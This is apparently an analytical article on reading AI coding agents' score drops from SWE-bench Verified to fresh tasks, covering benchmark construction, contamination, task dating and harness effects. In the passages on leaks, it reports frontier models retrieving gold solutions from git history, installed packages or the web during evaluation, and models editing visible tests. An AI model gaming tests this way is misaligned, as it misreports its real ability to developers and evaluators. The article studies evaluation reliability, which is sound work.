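# Score drops on freshly collected agent tasks as evidence of environment targeting

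## What a lower score on new tasks is taken to show

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a code repository, run commands and edit files until it submits a solution. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of tasks with automatic checks. The best-known benchmark for repairing real software is SWE-bench Verified. Agents that do well on it often do much worse on fresh tasks, which researchers collect or write after the benchmark came out, ideally after the release of the model under test. The drop is an agent's score on the benchmark minus its score on the fresh tasks, in percentage points. Several research groups interpret a large drop as a sign that training raised the benchmark score above what the agent can do on unfamiliar work. One possible cause is environment targeting, which means training on practice tasks that copy or closely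 resemble a benchmark, so that the benchmark score rises more than general ability does.

### From a GitHub issue to a benchmark score

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge. To build the tasks in *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

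Each task instance consists of a problem statement (the text of the issue, 195 words on average), the repository as it stood before the fix, and the tests. The human fix, or gold patch, is the reference solution. It changes an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, in repositories that average 438,000 lines. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests or the gold patch. A harness, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts, and limits on steps and context, runs the agent and then the tests. Some of these tests failed before the fix and check the repair, while others passed both before and after it and check that the agent has broken nothing else. A task counts as resolved only if all of them pass, and an agent's resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

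Faults in the tasks caused part of that low figure. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a hidden test that required a deprecation warning with exact wording, though the issue did not mention a warning. OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault in the problem statement or the tests, which removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, from the rest. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour.

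GPT-4o, with the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The score doubled without further training, because people had filtered the tasks. Models will therefore tend to score lower on a fresh set that has not been filtered in a comparable way, whether or not they saw the older tasks in training.

### The same task as a training environment

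*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) divides a SWE-bench task into two parts: the context (issue, repository snapshot, reference patch) and a "gym environment", an executable copy of the project with its test commands and scoring scripts. Reinforcement learning needs the gym environment. The model attempts a task, the harness runs the tests, and a pass earns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the rewarded sequences of actions more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of tasks. A training environment is an executable task with an automatic check, so any SWE-bench task qualifies as one.

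Researchers soon began to make such environments in bulk. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used SWE-bench's extraction script to obtain 2,438 executable tasks from 11 repositories outside the benchmark. They collected 491 successful runs on these tasks by stronger models and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate them, which is a simpler method than reinforcement learning. The share of Verified tasks the model resolved rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The gain is hard to dismiss as specific to the benchmark, because the model got stuck repeating a single action on 29.4% of the Verified tasks before training and did so less often afterwards, which ought to help it on any task, including new ones.

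The supply of tasks has grown since. *SWE-Master* (2026) draws on four open collections that together hold 27,661 tasks, about 55 times as many as Verified. One of the four is *SWE-rebench*, by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius, which uses an automated pipeline to produce both training and test tasks. The pipeline yielded 21,336 Python tasks for reinforcement learning and a selection of 294 that serves as a benchmark. In this case, a training environment differs from a test item in how it is used and in the date of the issue.

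Judging training environments by benchmark scores also creates a feedback loop. *daVinci-Env* (2026) compares its own environments with rival training methods by the resulting models' scores on Verified, which range from 40.2% for one earlier model to 66.0% for its own largest model. If researchers keep the sets of environments that raise the Verified score, the training tasks will drift towards the benchmark even when nobody copies a task.

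### Three sources of inflation

Contamination means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's own tasks or solutions. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues, fixes and tests are on public web pages that developers collect for training. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on the tasks. OpenAI's later statement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), compares the effect to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise an answer, but they will do better than students who never saw it.

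Familiarity with the 12 repositories is a broader advantage. Repeated exposure in training to a project's code, release notes and discussions helps a model find the relevant code and solve problems the way the maintainers usually do. This helps on every task from that project, including tasks whose fix the model never saw. OpenAI describes a task from the Django web framework whose hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced that parameter.

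The size of agents' advantage on familiar repositories is uncertain. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,319 tasks built from issues opened since January 2024. The best agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects, although the SWE-bench projects are on average more than three times as large. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the view that agents are over-adapted to the familiar repositories, but the support is weak. With only 216 tasks in one group, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

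The last of the three sources is training on environments in the same format as the benchmark, which is what the term environment targeting mainly describes. The training may not include any benchmark tasks or repositories. *R2E-Gym* (2025), for example, leaves out every repository that overlaps with SWE-bench before training on its 4,578 environments. But the model still practises the benchmark's format: a GitHub issue, a Python project, a hidden set of tests, and a fix that is usually short. Some of what it learns is real skill at repairing software, and some may be useful only in this format, such as the expectation that one small edit will be enough. These two kinds of learning are hard to separate, and when the environments include benchmark repositories or tasks, targeting also overlaps with the other two sources.

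### The inference and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, give the inference in its most careful early form. They ran the open-source agent framework OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their fresh tasks and then, with exactly the same settings, on Verified. The resolved rate was 19.25% on the fresh tasks and 43.20% on Verified, a drop of about 24 points, and they concluded that it raised concerns about overfitting to SWE-bench. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

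Premise 1: The agent's resolved rate is high on the established benchmark and low on fresh tasks.

The second premise is that the two sets are otherwise alike, with equally hard and equally sound tasks and the same harness, and that there are enough tasks and runs for the score difference to be reliable.

Conclusion: Training inflated the score on the established benchmark.

The first premise is a measurement, and nearly all the disagreement is about the second, which people who use the argument often skip. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that Claude Fable 5 falls from 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified to 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and that Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 88.6% to 69.2%. It treats the gap as the scale of benchmark inflation. However, Pro is designed to test longer and more demanding jobs than Verified. Some of the 15- and 19-point drops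 must come from that difference, and comparing the two scores alone doesn't show how much.

Four rival explanations can each produce a drop without any inflation:

- Harder tasks: the gold patches in Zhang and colleagues' fresh set average 102.6 changed lines (though the median is only 24), against 32.8 in the original SWE-bench.
- Faulty tasks: Badertdinov and colleagues concede that their automated pipeline may let through tasks that nobody could solve from the issue text alone, which lowers every score on them.
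- A different harness: GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% according to the program around it, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024.
- Chance: agents succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a resolved rate of 20% on 50 tasks has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

Researchers who find a drop have often suggested explanations besides overfitting. Pan and colleagues found that models scored consistently lower on their SWE-Gym tasks than on SWE-bench. They suggested that models and harnesses might have overfitted to SWE-bench, or that SWE-Gym might include more complicated projects, such as the data library pandas.

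Even if both premises hold, a drop does not identify which of the three sources inflated the old score. It may also understate the inflation, because most fresh sets keep the SWE-bench format. A model trained on thousands of similar environments also does better on the fresh tasks, so both scores rise and the gap between them need not widen. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that the model was not trained for the format.

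Targeting predicts that score drops will differ between models, which the rival explanations mostly do not. Harder or faulty tasks lower the score of every model that attempts them. Targeting depends on what each developer trained on, so two models of similar ability should show different drops. The models must be of similar ability because a weak model's score has little room to fall. One model that Badertdinov and colleagues tested resolved 4.9% of Verified, so its score could not have dropped by more than 4.9 percentage points.

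Their results include a near-ideal comparison between two releases of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024 and March 2025. On fresh tasks from March and April 2025, they score about the same, at 21.9% and 21.3%. On Verified, the later release leads by 39.7% to 35.2%, so it drops 18.4 points on the fresh tasks, while the earlier one drops 13.3. Taken alone, these scores suggest that three months of work improved the benchmark score and little else. On tasks from January 2025, though, the later release leads by 21.7% to 19.1%, proportionally about the same gain as on Verified. It may have seen some of those tasks, since they predate its release. The pair shows the pattern to look for, but using tasks from a different month can remove it.

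### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For a year and a half after SWE-bench Verified was released, laboratories quoted their scores on it when they launched a model. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting those scores. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It gave two reasons for dropping Verified. Many of the tasks that models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions, and every leading model it probed could reproduce the gold patch or the exact problem text of certain tasks. In OpenAI's view, gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training.

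The research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own runs of the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Not every change in a score is due to training. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, the results of the models it re-ran improved significantly.

Anthropic still publishes a SWE-bench Verified score on the day it releases a model, according to *Vibe Coding*, while the other laboratories largely do not. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that companies choose tools by such scores, and wants every leaderboard to come with a published audit that includes checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified, but in July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,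 which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

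## Choosing fresh tasks and checking that the model has not seen them

OpenAI has raised doubts about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so measuring a score drop requires other tasks that the model under test has not seen. These come from automated pipelines that mine recent bug fixes on GitHub, from new programming contests, and from engineers who write tasks by hand.

Mined tasks match SWE-bench most closely. They keep its format, so fewer differences between the old and new sets can explain a score drop, but this also makes them poor at showing whether a model has practiced on the format itself.

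Contest problems have the clearest dates, because organisers publish them on the day of the contest and normally keep the text and solutions secret until then. LiveCodeBench, which *SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov et al., 2025) credits with pioneering the regularly updated benchmark, collects such problems. They are self-contained algorithm puzzles, with no repository to search and no existing code to break. So a lower score on this year's contest problems than on last year's can reveal memorised answers, but it is almost no evidence about training on SWE-bench-like environments.

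Newly written tasks give the strongest protection against memorised answers, since no solution exists until the author writes one. They are expensive to write, so the sets are small, and authors usually aim for longer and harder tasks than the typical SWE-bench issue. A score drop from SWE-bench Verified to such a set therefore combines the effects of novelty and difficulty.

### From 450,000 pull requests to 294 tasks

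Mining follows the steps used to build SWE-bench but automates most of the manual work. Badertdinov and colleagues started SWE-rebench from GitHub Archive, a public daily log of activity on GitHub, and copied the relevant repositories with their full histories. This gave them about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues opened before 1 May 2025, from more than 30,000 projects. Each project has a licence that allows broad reuse, and Python makes up over 75% of its code.

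The team then kept a pull request only if its project had merged it, it was not linked to several issues, the issue text was longer than 10 characters, and it changed between 1 and 15 files, including both tests and other code. This left about 153,400 candidates. For each one, the changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch.

Installation is the hardest step to automate. Old code runs only with compatible versions of the libraries it uses, and SWE-bench relied on versions worked out by hand for its 12 projects. Badertdinov and colleagues instead had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read each project's README and set-up files and write up to three installation recipes per task. When a recipe failed, the model used the error log to revise it. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

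To check the method, the team tried it on 18 SWE-bench tasks that people had already configured. It succeeded on 8 with three recipes per task and on 9 with ten recipes. Some failures came from test output that the software could not parse, which can happen with Django, one of the projects in SWE-bench. A mined set therefore leans towards projects that install easily and report their tests in a standard way, and these may not be the projects that SWE-bench draws on.

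The pipeline then ran SWE-bench's fail-then-pass check of the gold patch in a container, an isolated copy of the software a project needs. For the tasks that passed, the team recorded the exact version of each library so that later updates could not break them. The check shows that the human fix satisfies the tests, but not that a programmer who has read only the issue could write a fix that satisfies them.

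OpenAI paid developers to annotate tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on those annotations to predict three labels: whether the issue is clear, whether the fix would take more than an hour, and whether the tests accept correct solutions. On 413 examples held out from training, the predictions matched the human labels 79%, 81% and 67% of the time. The clarity predictions did no better than always giving the most common label, which would have been right for 329 of the 413 issues, or 80%.

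Each task comes with its labels, and users decide whether to filter on them. The pipeline yielded 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, about one in seven of the filtered candidates.

Badertdinov and colleagues cut this pool down to a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Each task had to have an issue opened in 2025, written in English and 16 to 1,000 words long, and a gold patch of at most 500 words in at most three files. The model's difficulty label had to be low or moderate, and no more than 50 tests could go from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests crashed because they used a function or attribute that did not exist yet, since an agent would have to guess its exact name. The pool and the benchmark differ considerably in difficulty, so a drop "on SWE-rebench" is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which of the two was used.

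The benchmark has grown since then. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 Python tasks in monthly batches. The February 2026 batch on the team's public leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) has 57 tasks from 46 repositories, so a single task is worth nearly two percentage points. The next update covered March, April and part of May 2026 in one batch of 110 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, a secondary source. The team may have combined the months because monthly batches are so small.

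The tasks have changed too. In February 2026 the team began giving some problem statements the names and signatures of functions that the hidden tests call. This makes those tasks fairer, but it also means that a trend across the monthly batches partly reflects changes in how the team writes the tasks.

### How SWE-bench-Live and SWE-MERA differ

To build SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues started with 8,577 popular Python repositories, each with more than 1,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). They kept the 3,316 that met requirements on activity, number of copies made by other developers, and share of Python code, and then narrowed these to the 2,609 with a valid licence. The first release contained 1,319 tasks from 93 of these repositories.

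Zhang and colleagues install projects more like a human developer would. Their agent, RepoLaunch, opens a container, runs commands, reads the errors and searches the web when it gets stuck, and a second agent checks that the project's tests run. The installer can fetch only library versions that were available at the date of the repository snapshot. This restriction was added to stop newer libraries from breaking old code, but it also prevents a later release of the project, with the fix inside it, from being installed as a dependency.

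SWE-bench-Live ran the fail-then-pass check several times and discarded any task whose results varied, but no person or model judged whether a task's issue was clear. Unclear tasks therefore remain in the benchmark unflagged, whereas SWE-rebench has labels intended to flag them.

SWE-MERA takes the opposite approach to popularity. Adamenko and colleagues accept any Python repository with 10 stars and 10 forks (copies by other developers) that has an open-source licence and recent activity. They insist on a one-to-one match, so that each pull request closes exactly one issue and each issue has exactly one pull request. Their figures for January to June 2025 show where candidates disappear:

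| Stage | Issues left |
|---|---|
| Issue updated in the period | 339,000 |
| Issue closed, with a merged pull request | 98,000 |
| One issue matched to one pull request | 55,000 |
| Issue text long enough | 51,000 |
| Pull request changes code and tests | 30,000 |
| Project builds | 9,000 |
| Task runs from start to finish | 1,600 |
| Model accepts the task | 528 |

In the last step, the model Qwen3-32B scores each task from 1 to 10 on the correctness of the task, the correctness of its tests and the completeness of its tests. Adamenko and colleagues removed every task in the bottom quarter on any of these scores, which was two thirds of the tasks that had reached this step. Because the cutoff is relative, it removes a similar share whether a month's tasks are good or bad, so the quality of the remaining tasks can still vary between batches.

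The three sets also differ in how recent their tasks are. SWE-bench-Live reached 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories in June 2025, according to the project's site (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The team plans monthly updates, but in March 2026 the June 2025 update was still the latest on the site. When its paper appeared, SWE-MERA had 728 tasks dated from September 2024 to June 2025. Adamenko and colleagues describe a monthly pipeline but expect to run it quarterly, and they estimate that including older tasks would yield about 10,000. Of the three, only SWE-rebench has documented tasks from 2026 for testing models released that year.

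### Tasks without a public solution

The main set of newly written tasks is Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026), published at the end of May. (An unrelated coding model from 2025 has the same name.) The set has 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust, drawn from work on 91 active open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never submitted to the projects. When DeepSWE came out, GitHub therefore had no issue, pull request or discussion of these tasks for a model to have memorised.

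DeepSWE also differs from SWE-bench in its grading. Instead of reusing the tests from an original fix, it has a separate checking program for each task, which examines what the code does and leaves the implementation to the agent. According to a talk on the benchmark summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the median project supplies one task, while SWE-Bench Pro takes a much larger number from about forty repositories. Familiarity with a few projects can therefore do little to raise a model's score on DeepSWE.

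These advantages make DeepSWE a good test of whether a model can do unfamiliar work, but it is poorly suited to measuring the score drop from SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve designed the tasks to be long, and four of the five languages are absent from Verified. A model could therefore score much lower on DeepSWE even if its Verified score were not inflated.

Pigott (2026) checks the graders more thoroughly in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 change requests by practising engineers in 87 projects and 11 languages. Before releasing a task, he confirms that the reference solution earns full marks and that both the untouched repository and a change with no effect earn zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately misleading solutions, which the grader must classify correctly. A fail-then-pass check doesn't include such solutions, so it can't detect tests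 that a lazy patch would satisfy.

However, Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because current frontier models found them difficult. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate strong models, but it makes the set unsuitable for measuring a drop. If a researcher collects tasks that today's models fail, those models will score low on them whatever their training. Some of those failures were also bad luck on a particular run, which lowers the scores of the models used in the selection but not those of other models.

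### Which date counts

A mined task has at least two dates. The problem becomes public when someone opens the issue, and the solution becomes public when a developer opens the pull request, which may be weeks or years later. Anyone can read the proposed change before it is merged. The model also has two dates, its release and its knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing.

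| Where the issue and its fix fall | What the model may have met in training |
|---|---|
| Both before the knowledge cutoff | The problem, the discussion, the fix and the tests |
| Issue before the cutoff, fix after it | The problem and the discussion, which sometimes includes a proposed fix |
| Both after the cutoff but before release | Probably nothing in the main body of training text, but possibly the whole task in a later stage of training |
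| Both after release | Nothing, as long as the developer has not updated the model since |

Researchers are most likely to overlook the third row. A knowledge cutoff describes most of the text a model learned from, but reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and its environments can be newer than that text. Environment targeting happens at this stage, so a task created after the cutoff but before the model's release may have been used in training. The strict rule is that the issue must be newer than the release of the exact model version being tested.

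The builders of a "live" benchmark intend to keep adding tasks, but its existing tasks may be of any age. SWE-bench-Live begins with issues from January 2024. The four models that Zhang and colleagues tested have version dates between November 2024 and April 2025, so the early tasks almost certainly predate the knowledge cutoffs of some of them.

The issues are spread fairly evenly from 1 January 2024 to 20 April 2025. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that produced the best result is dated 19 February 2025, so about 87% of the tasks are older than the model. Nearly all of them are older than GPT-4.1, which is dated 14 April 2025.

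Exposure to the fresh tasks would not explain the 24-point drop that Zhang and colleagues measured. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seen some of those tasks, its score on them would have been higher and the drop smaller. Leaks of fresh tasks generally hide inflation in the original score, so a large drop can still be evidence of inflation, but a small one is impossible to interpret. Leaks are a bigger problem when comparing models, because the model with the latest cutoff benefits most from them.

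To flag possible contamination in SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues compare each issue's creation date with the model's release date, and the leaderboard shows a result in red if it includes any task older than the model. In the February 2026 batch, the version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025 predates the window, while the version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026 is newer than every task in it. Both appear in the same ranking, so a reader who ignores the colours will compare a clean score with one that may be contaminated.

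Marking can't remove the delay. A team can collect tasks only after developers have fixed the issues, so the newest model has usually come out after the newest batch, and a clean result has to wait. The 2025 DeepSeek comparison also has a small flaw under this rule. The later release of DeepSeek-V3 is dated 24 March and the fresh tasks come from March and April, so some may be up to three weeks older than the model. This overlap probably didn't matter much, because a developer would have had to train on those issues almost as soon as they appeared.

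For SWE-MERA, Adamenko and colleagues instead select pull requests by merge date. An issue may have been open for a long time before then, so a recent merge date is better evidence that the model has not seen the solution than that it has not seen the problem text. A slider on their website shows how scores change with the date of the tasks, which helps only if the user knows the model's own dates.

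Even if every task is newer than the model's training data, the model may already be familiar with the project. Zhang and colleagues drew about a sixth of their first tasks from SWE-bench's own projects. Of the 100 tasks that Andriushchenko lists as a sample of the SWE-rebench leaderboard set, eight come from SymPy, astropy or xarray, all SWE-bench projects. Ten more come from one other project, the SQL translator sqlglot. A model that has learned how sqlglot's maintainers usually fix issues has an advantage on a tenth of that sample.

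### Leaks that dates do not catch

An agent that doesn't remember a solution may still find one during the test, and the first place to check is the repository itself. Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, keeps every saved state of a project. When a benchmark's builders reset a project to the point before a fix, their copy can still contain later states, including the human solution.

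Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a design meant to prevent contamination, but the benchmark still had this problem. The data company Scale took its public tasks from projects with strict copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms, hoping that model developers would keep such code out of their training data. It also built a private set from the code of start-up companies. These precautions are meant to limit what a model learns in training, and they don't prevent it from finding a solution inside the container.

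In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks remained in the repository history. EarlyTerms' *DeepSWE* (2026), a short web entry, reports that a Datacurve audit found Claude Opus models retrieving solutions from that history. The entry is a thin source, and Datacurve has an interest in the failings of a rival benchmark, but anyone with a copy of the tasks can easily check the history for solutions.

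Models can also find the fix on the web, normally with a single search, because mined tasks come from public projects. On 28 July 2026, Scale announced that it had changed the dataset for its test-writing benchmark, one of the three in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, because frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the original projects' fixes. Some downloaded them from the internet, and others found them in git or in the source files of installed packages.

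This behaviour gets more common as models get better at using tools, so older results are a poor guide to it. The SWE-rebench team switches off web search in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Junie, another commercial agent, has no such switch, so the team checked its runs by hand. Switching off web search is only a partial remedy, because an agent with a command line can still download a page, as Scale Labs observed. Cutting the container's internet connection is safer, and DeepSWE runs its agents that way.

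Sometimes the issue contains the answer, for example when the person who reported the bug also pasted in a fix. Adamenko and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 32.67% of successful patches on SWE-bench involved a solution that had leaked directly. They use their model's scores to remove such tasks from SWE-MERA. If a fresh set excludes tasks that contain their own answers and the old set keeps them, even a model that has trained on neither will score lower on the fresh one.

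Evaluators have to check both the established benchmark and the fresh set for all of these leaks. A leak in the benchmark widens the score drop and a leak in the fresh set narrows it, though training caused neither change.

### Publication and ageing

Once a fresh task set is published, later models may train on it. The SWE-rebench team released ready-made containers for all its leaderboard tasks in July 2025 and added links to the original pull requests that September. Both steps make the results easier to verify, but they also make the tasks, tests and solutions easier to include in training data. Although DeepSWE's solutions were never sent to the projects, Datacurve includes a reference solution for each task in the public download. The tasks were new to models trained before the end of May 2026, but they will be new to later models only if developers leave the download out of the training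 data.

The methods used to collect fresh test tasks also produce training environments. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extends the SWE-rebench collection to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages and adds more than 120,000 tasks whose problem statements a model wrote from pull requests. A developer who trains on these has seen none of next month's leaderboard tasks, but has practised on thousands built in almost the same way.

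Datacurve is in a similar position. It builds training data for demanding coding work, and AI Engineer's summary presents evaluation as part of that business, since the company needs to know whether its data improves models. A company that makes both the training data and the evaluation could make them resemble each other, even unintentionally. I have found no evidence...

Keeping tasks private helps them stay fresh for longer. Pigott released 24 of his 100 tasks with their graders and kept the other 76 private, but this means outsiders can't inspect most of the set for unclear problems or faulty tests, which are the usual alternative explanations for a low score.

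### A checklist

Before reading anything into a drop, a researcher can work through the following points.

1. Write down the exact dated version of each model, its release date and the knowledge cutoff that its developer gives.
2. Record when each issue was opened and when the pull request appeared.

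## Running the old and the new tasks under the same conditions

If a researcher runs a model on fresh tasks and subtracts the result from the SWE-bench Verified score that the model's developer published, the difference includes the effects of everything the two teams did differently. Anthropic published a Verified score of 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a secondary compilation of the company's announcements. The same model scored about 20 points lower in Zhang and colleagues' own Verified run. Had they subtracted their fresh score from Anthropic's figure, the drop would have been 44 points instead of 24, and the extra 20 points would have come from the set-up.

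### What differs between two evaluations

Tools are the most visible difference. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran OpenAI's models on that benchmark in both Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The larger model therefore led by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. For the older GPT-5, the gap between harnesses reached 25 points.

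The effect also varies between models from different developers. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an aggregator page, lists resolved rates on Verified for several models in three open-source harnesses:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
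| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Suppose a researcher took the Verified scores from SWE-agent and ran the fresh tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Even if the fresh tasks were as hard as the old ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would show a drop of nearly 8 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next would show none. Environment targeting also predicts unequal drops in models of similar ability, so mismatched harnesses can produce the same pattern.

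A model sometimes scores lower in its developer's own agent than in another one. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) run by Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, GPT-5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 resolves 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The runs in the commercial agents took about a quarter of the time and cost less than half as much, so those agents may have done less reasoning on each task. Commercial agents are also designed for interactive use. The SWE-rebench team found that they sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, and an automated run then ends without any code change.

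Reasoning effort can also differ between runs. TheWinCentral, a technology news site and a weak source, reports that raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to the highest level increased its SWE-rebench score from 58.9% to 62.7%, at more than twice the cost. SWE-rebench lists GPT-5.4 at medium effort, whereas the OpenAI figures that CAIS tried to reproduce were for the highest effort.

A prompt can change a model's score without changing its skill at repairing code. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests, because it might otherwise rename a method, update the visible tests to match, and then fail the hidden ones. According to Keenable, Anthropic noted that it got its 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt.

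Limits determine when an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. A step limit caps the number of actions, a context limit caps how much text the model can take in at once, and a token budget caps the total it may read and write. Until February 2026, SWE-rebench allowed 80 steps. When the team doubled this for GPT-5 at high effort, the model's resolved rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. The 80-step limit would have affected other models more. After SWE-rebench removed it, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 154 steps per task, so the old limit would have stopped many of its attempts before they finished.

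Some published scores come from several attempts at each task. Badertdinov and colleagues say that best-of-several sampling makes scores incomparable, as does wrongly reporting the share of tasks solved in any of several tries as a single-try score. In their results, the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of Verified on an average run but solved 57.4% in at least one of five. A system that made five attempts and always recognised a correct one would score 57.4%. Subtracting the model's single-attempt score on fresh tasks, 21.3%, from that figure instead of from 39.7% would double the drop from 18 points to 36. Real systems choose less well, so their scores fall somewhere in between.

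Running both task sets in one harness removes all of these differences, but not the effect of tuning the harness to the old tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues note that teams often develop harnesses on subsets of SWE-bench, adjusting prompts and tools until the score rises. Such a harness suits the old tasks better than the new ones, so even a model trained on neither set would score lower on the new tasks. A plain harness is less prone to this problem. The SWE-bench team maintains mini-SWE-agent for comparing models and says it does not tune the set-up to raise scores.

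The computing resources available to the agent also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied only these resources and kept the model, harness and tasks fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Part of the gain came from containers no longer crashing when memory use briefly spiked, and the rest came from agents being able to install large libraries or run heavy test suites. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving agents five times the memory added 1.54 points. The effect is small, but if the projects in a fresh set need more memory than those in SWE-bench Verified, the same limit would lower scores more on the fresh set.

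Rules on internet access differ too. Epoch AI cuts the network and deletes any repository history from after the issue. CAIS hides the history and blocks five GitHub addresses. Under SWE-rebench's prompt, the model may install missing packages with the usual tools, which implies some connection to a package server. Looser rules give a larger advantage to agents that look up fixes.

Finally, not everyone runs all 500 tasks. Epoch AI uses 484, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This makes little difference. Removing Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

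### SWE-rebench's protocol and its changes

Badertdinov and colleagues designed SWE-rebench to hold most of these things fixed. They run every model themselves in the same minimal ReAct-style harness, a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Every model gets the same prompt, the sampling settings its developer recommends and at most 128,000 tokens of context. Each model attempts the full set of tasks five times. The team reports the average resolved rate, its standard error across the five runs, and pass@5, the share of tasks solved in at least one run.

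The 2025 SWE-rebench paper ran Verified through the same procedure as the fresh tasks, so its DeepSeek drops are more trustworthy than most. But the public leaderboard shows results only on the fresh tasks. Anyone who wants the drop for a 2026 model has to run Verified in the SWE-rebench harness or use a score from elsewhere.

The protocol has also changed:

| Element | First version, 2025 | Leaderboard, spring 2026 |
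|---|---|---|
| Form of actions | Commands written as text | Text or native tool calls (since June 2025) |
| Worked example in the prompt | Included | Removed in February 2026 |
| Step limit | 80 | None since February 2026 |
| Context limit | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Earlier reasoning of OpenAI models | Mostly discarded between steps | Kept since November 2025 |
| Runs per model | Five | Five |
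| Commercial agents | None | Claude Code, Codex, Junie and Cursor, for reference |

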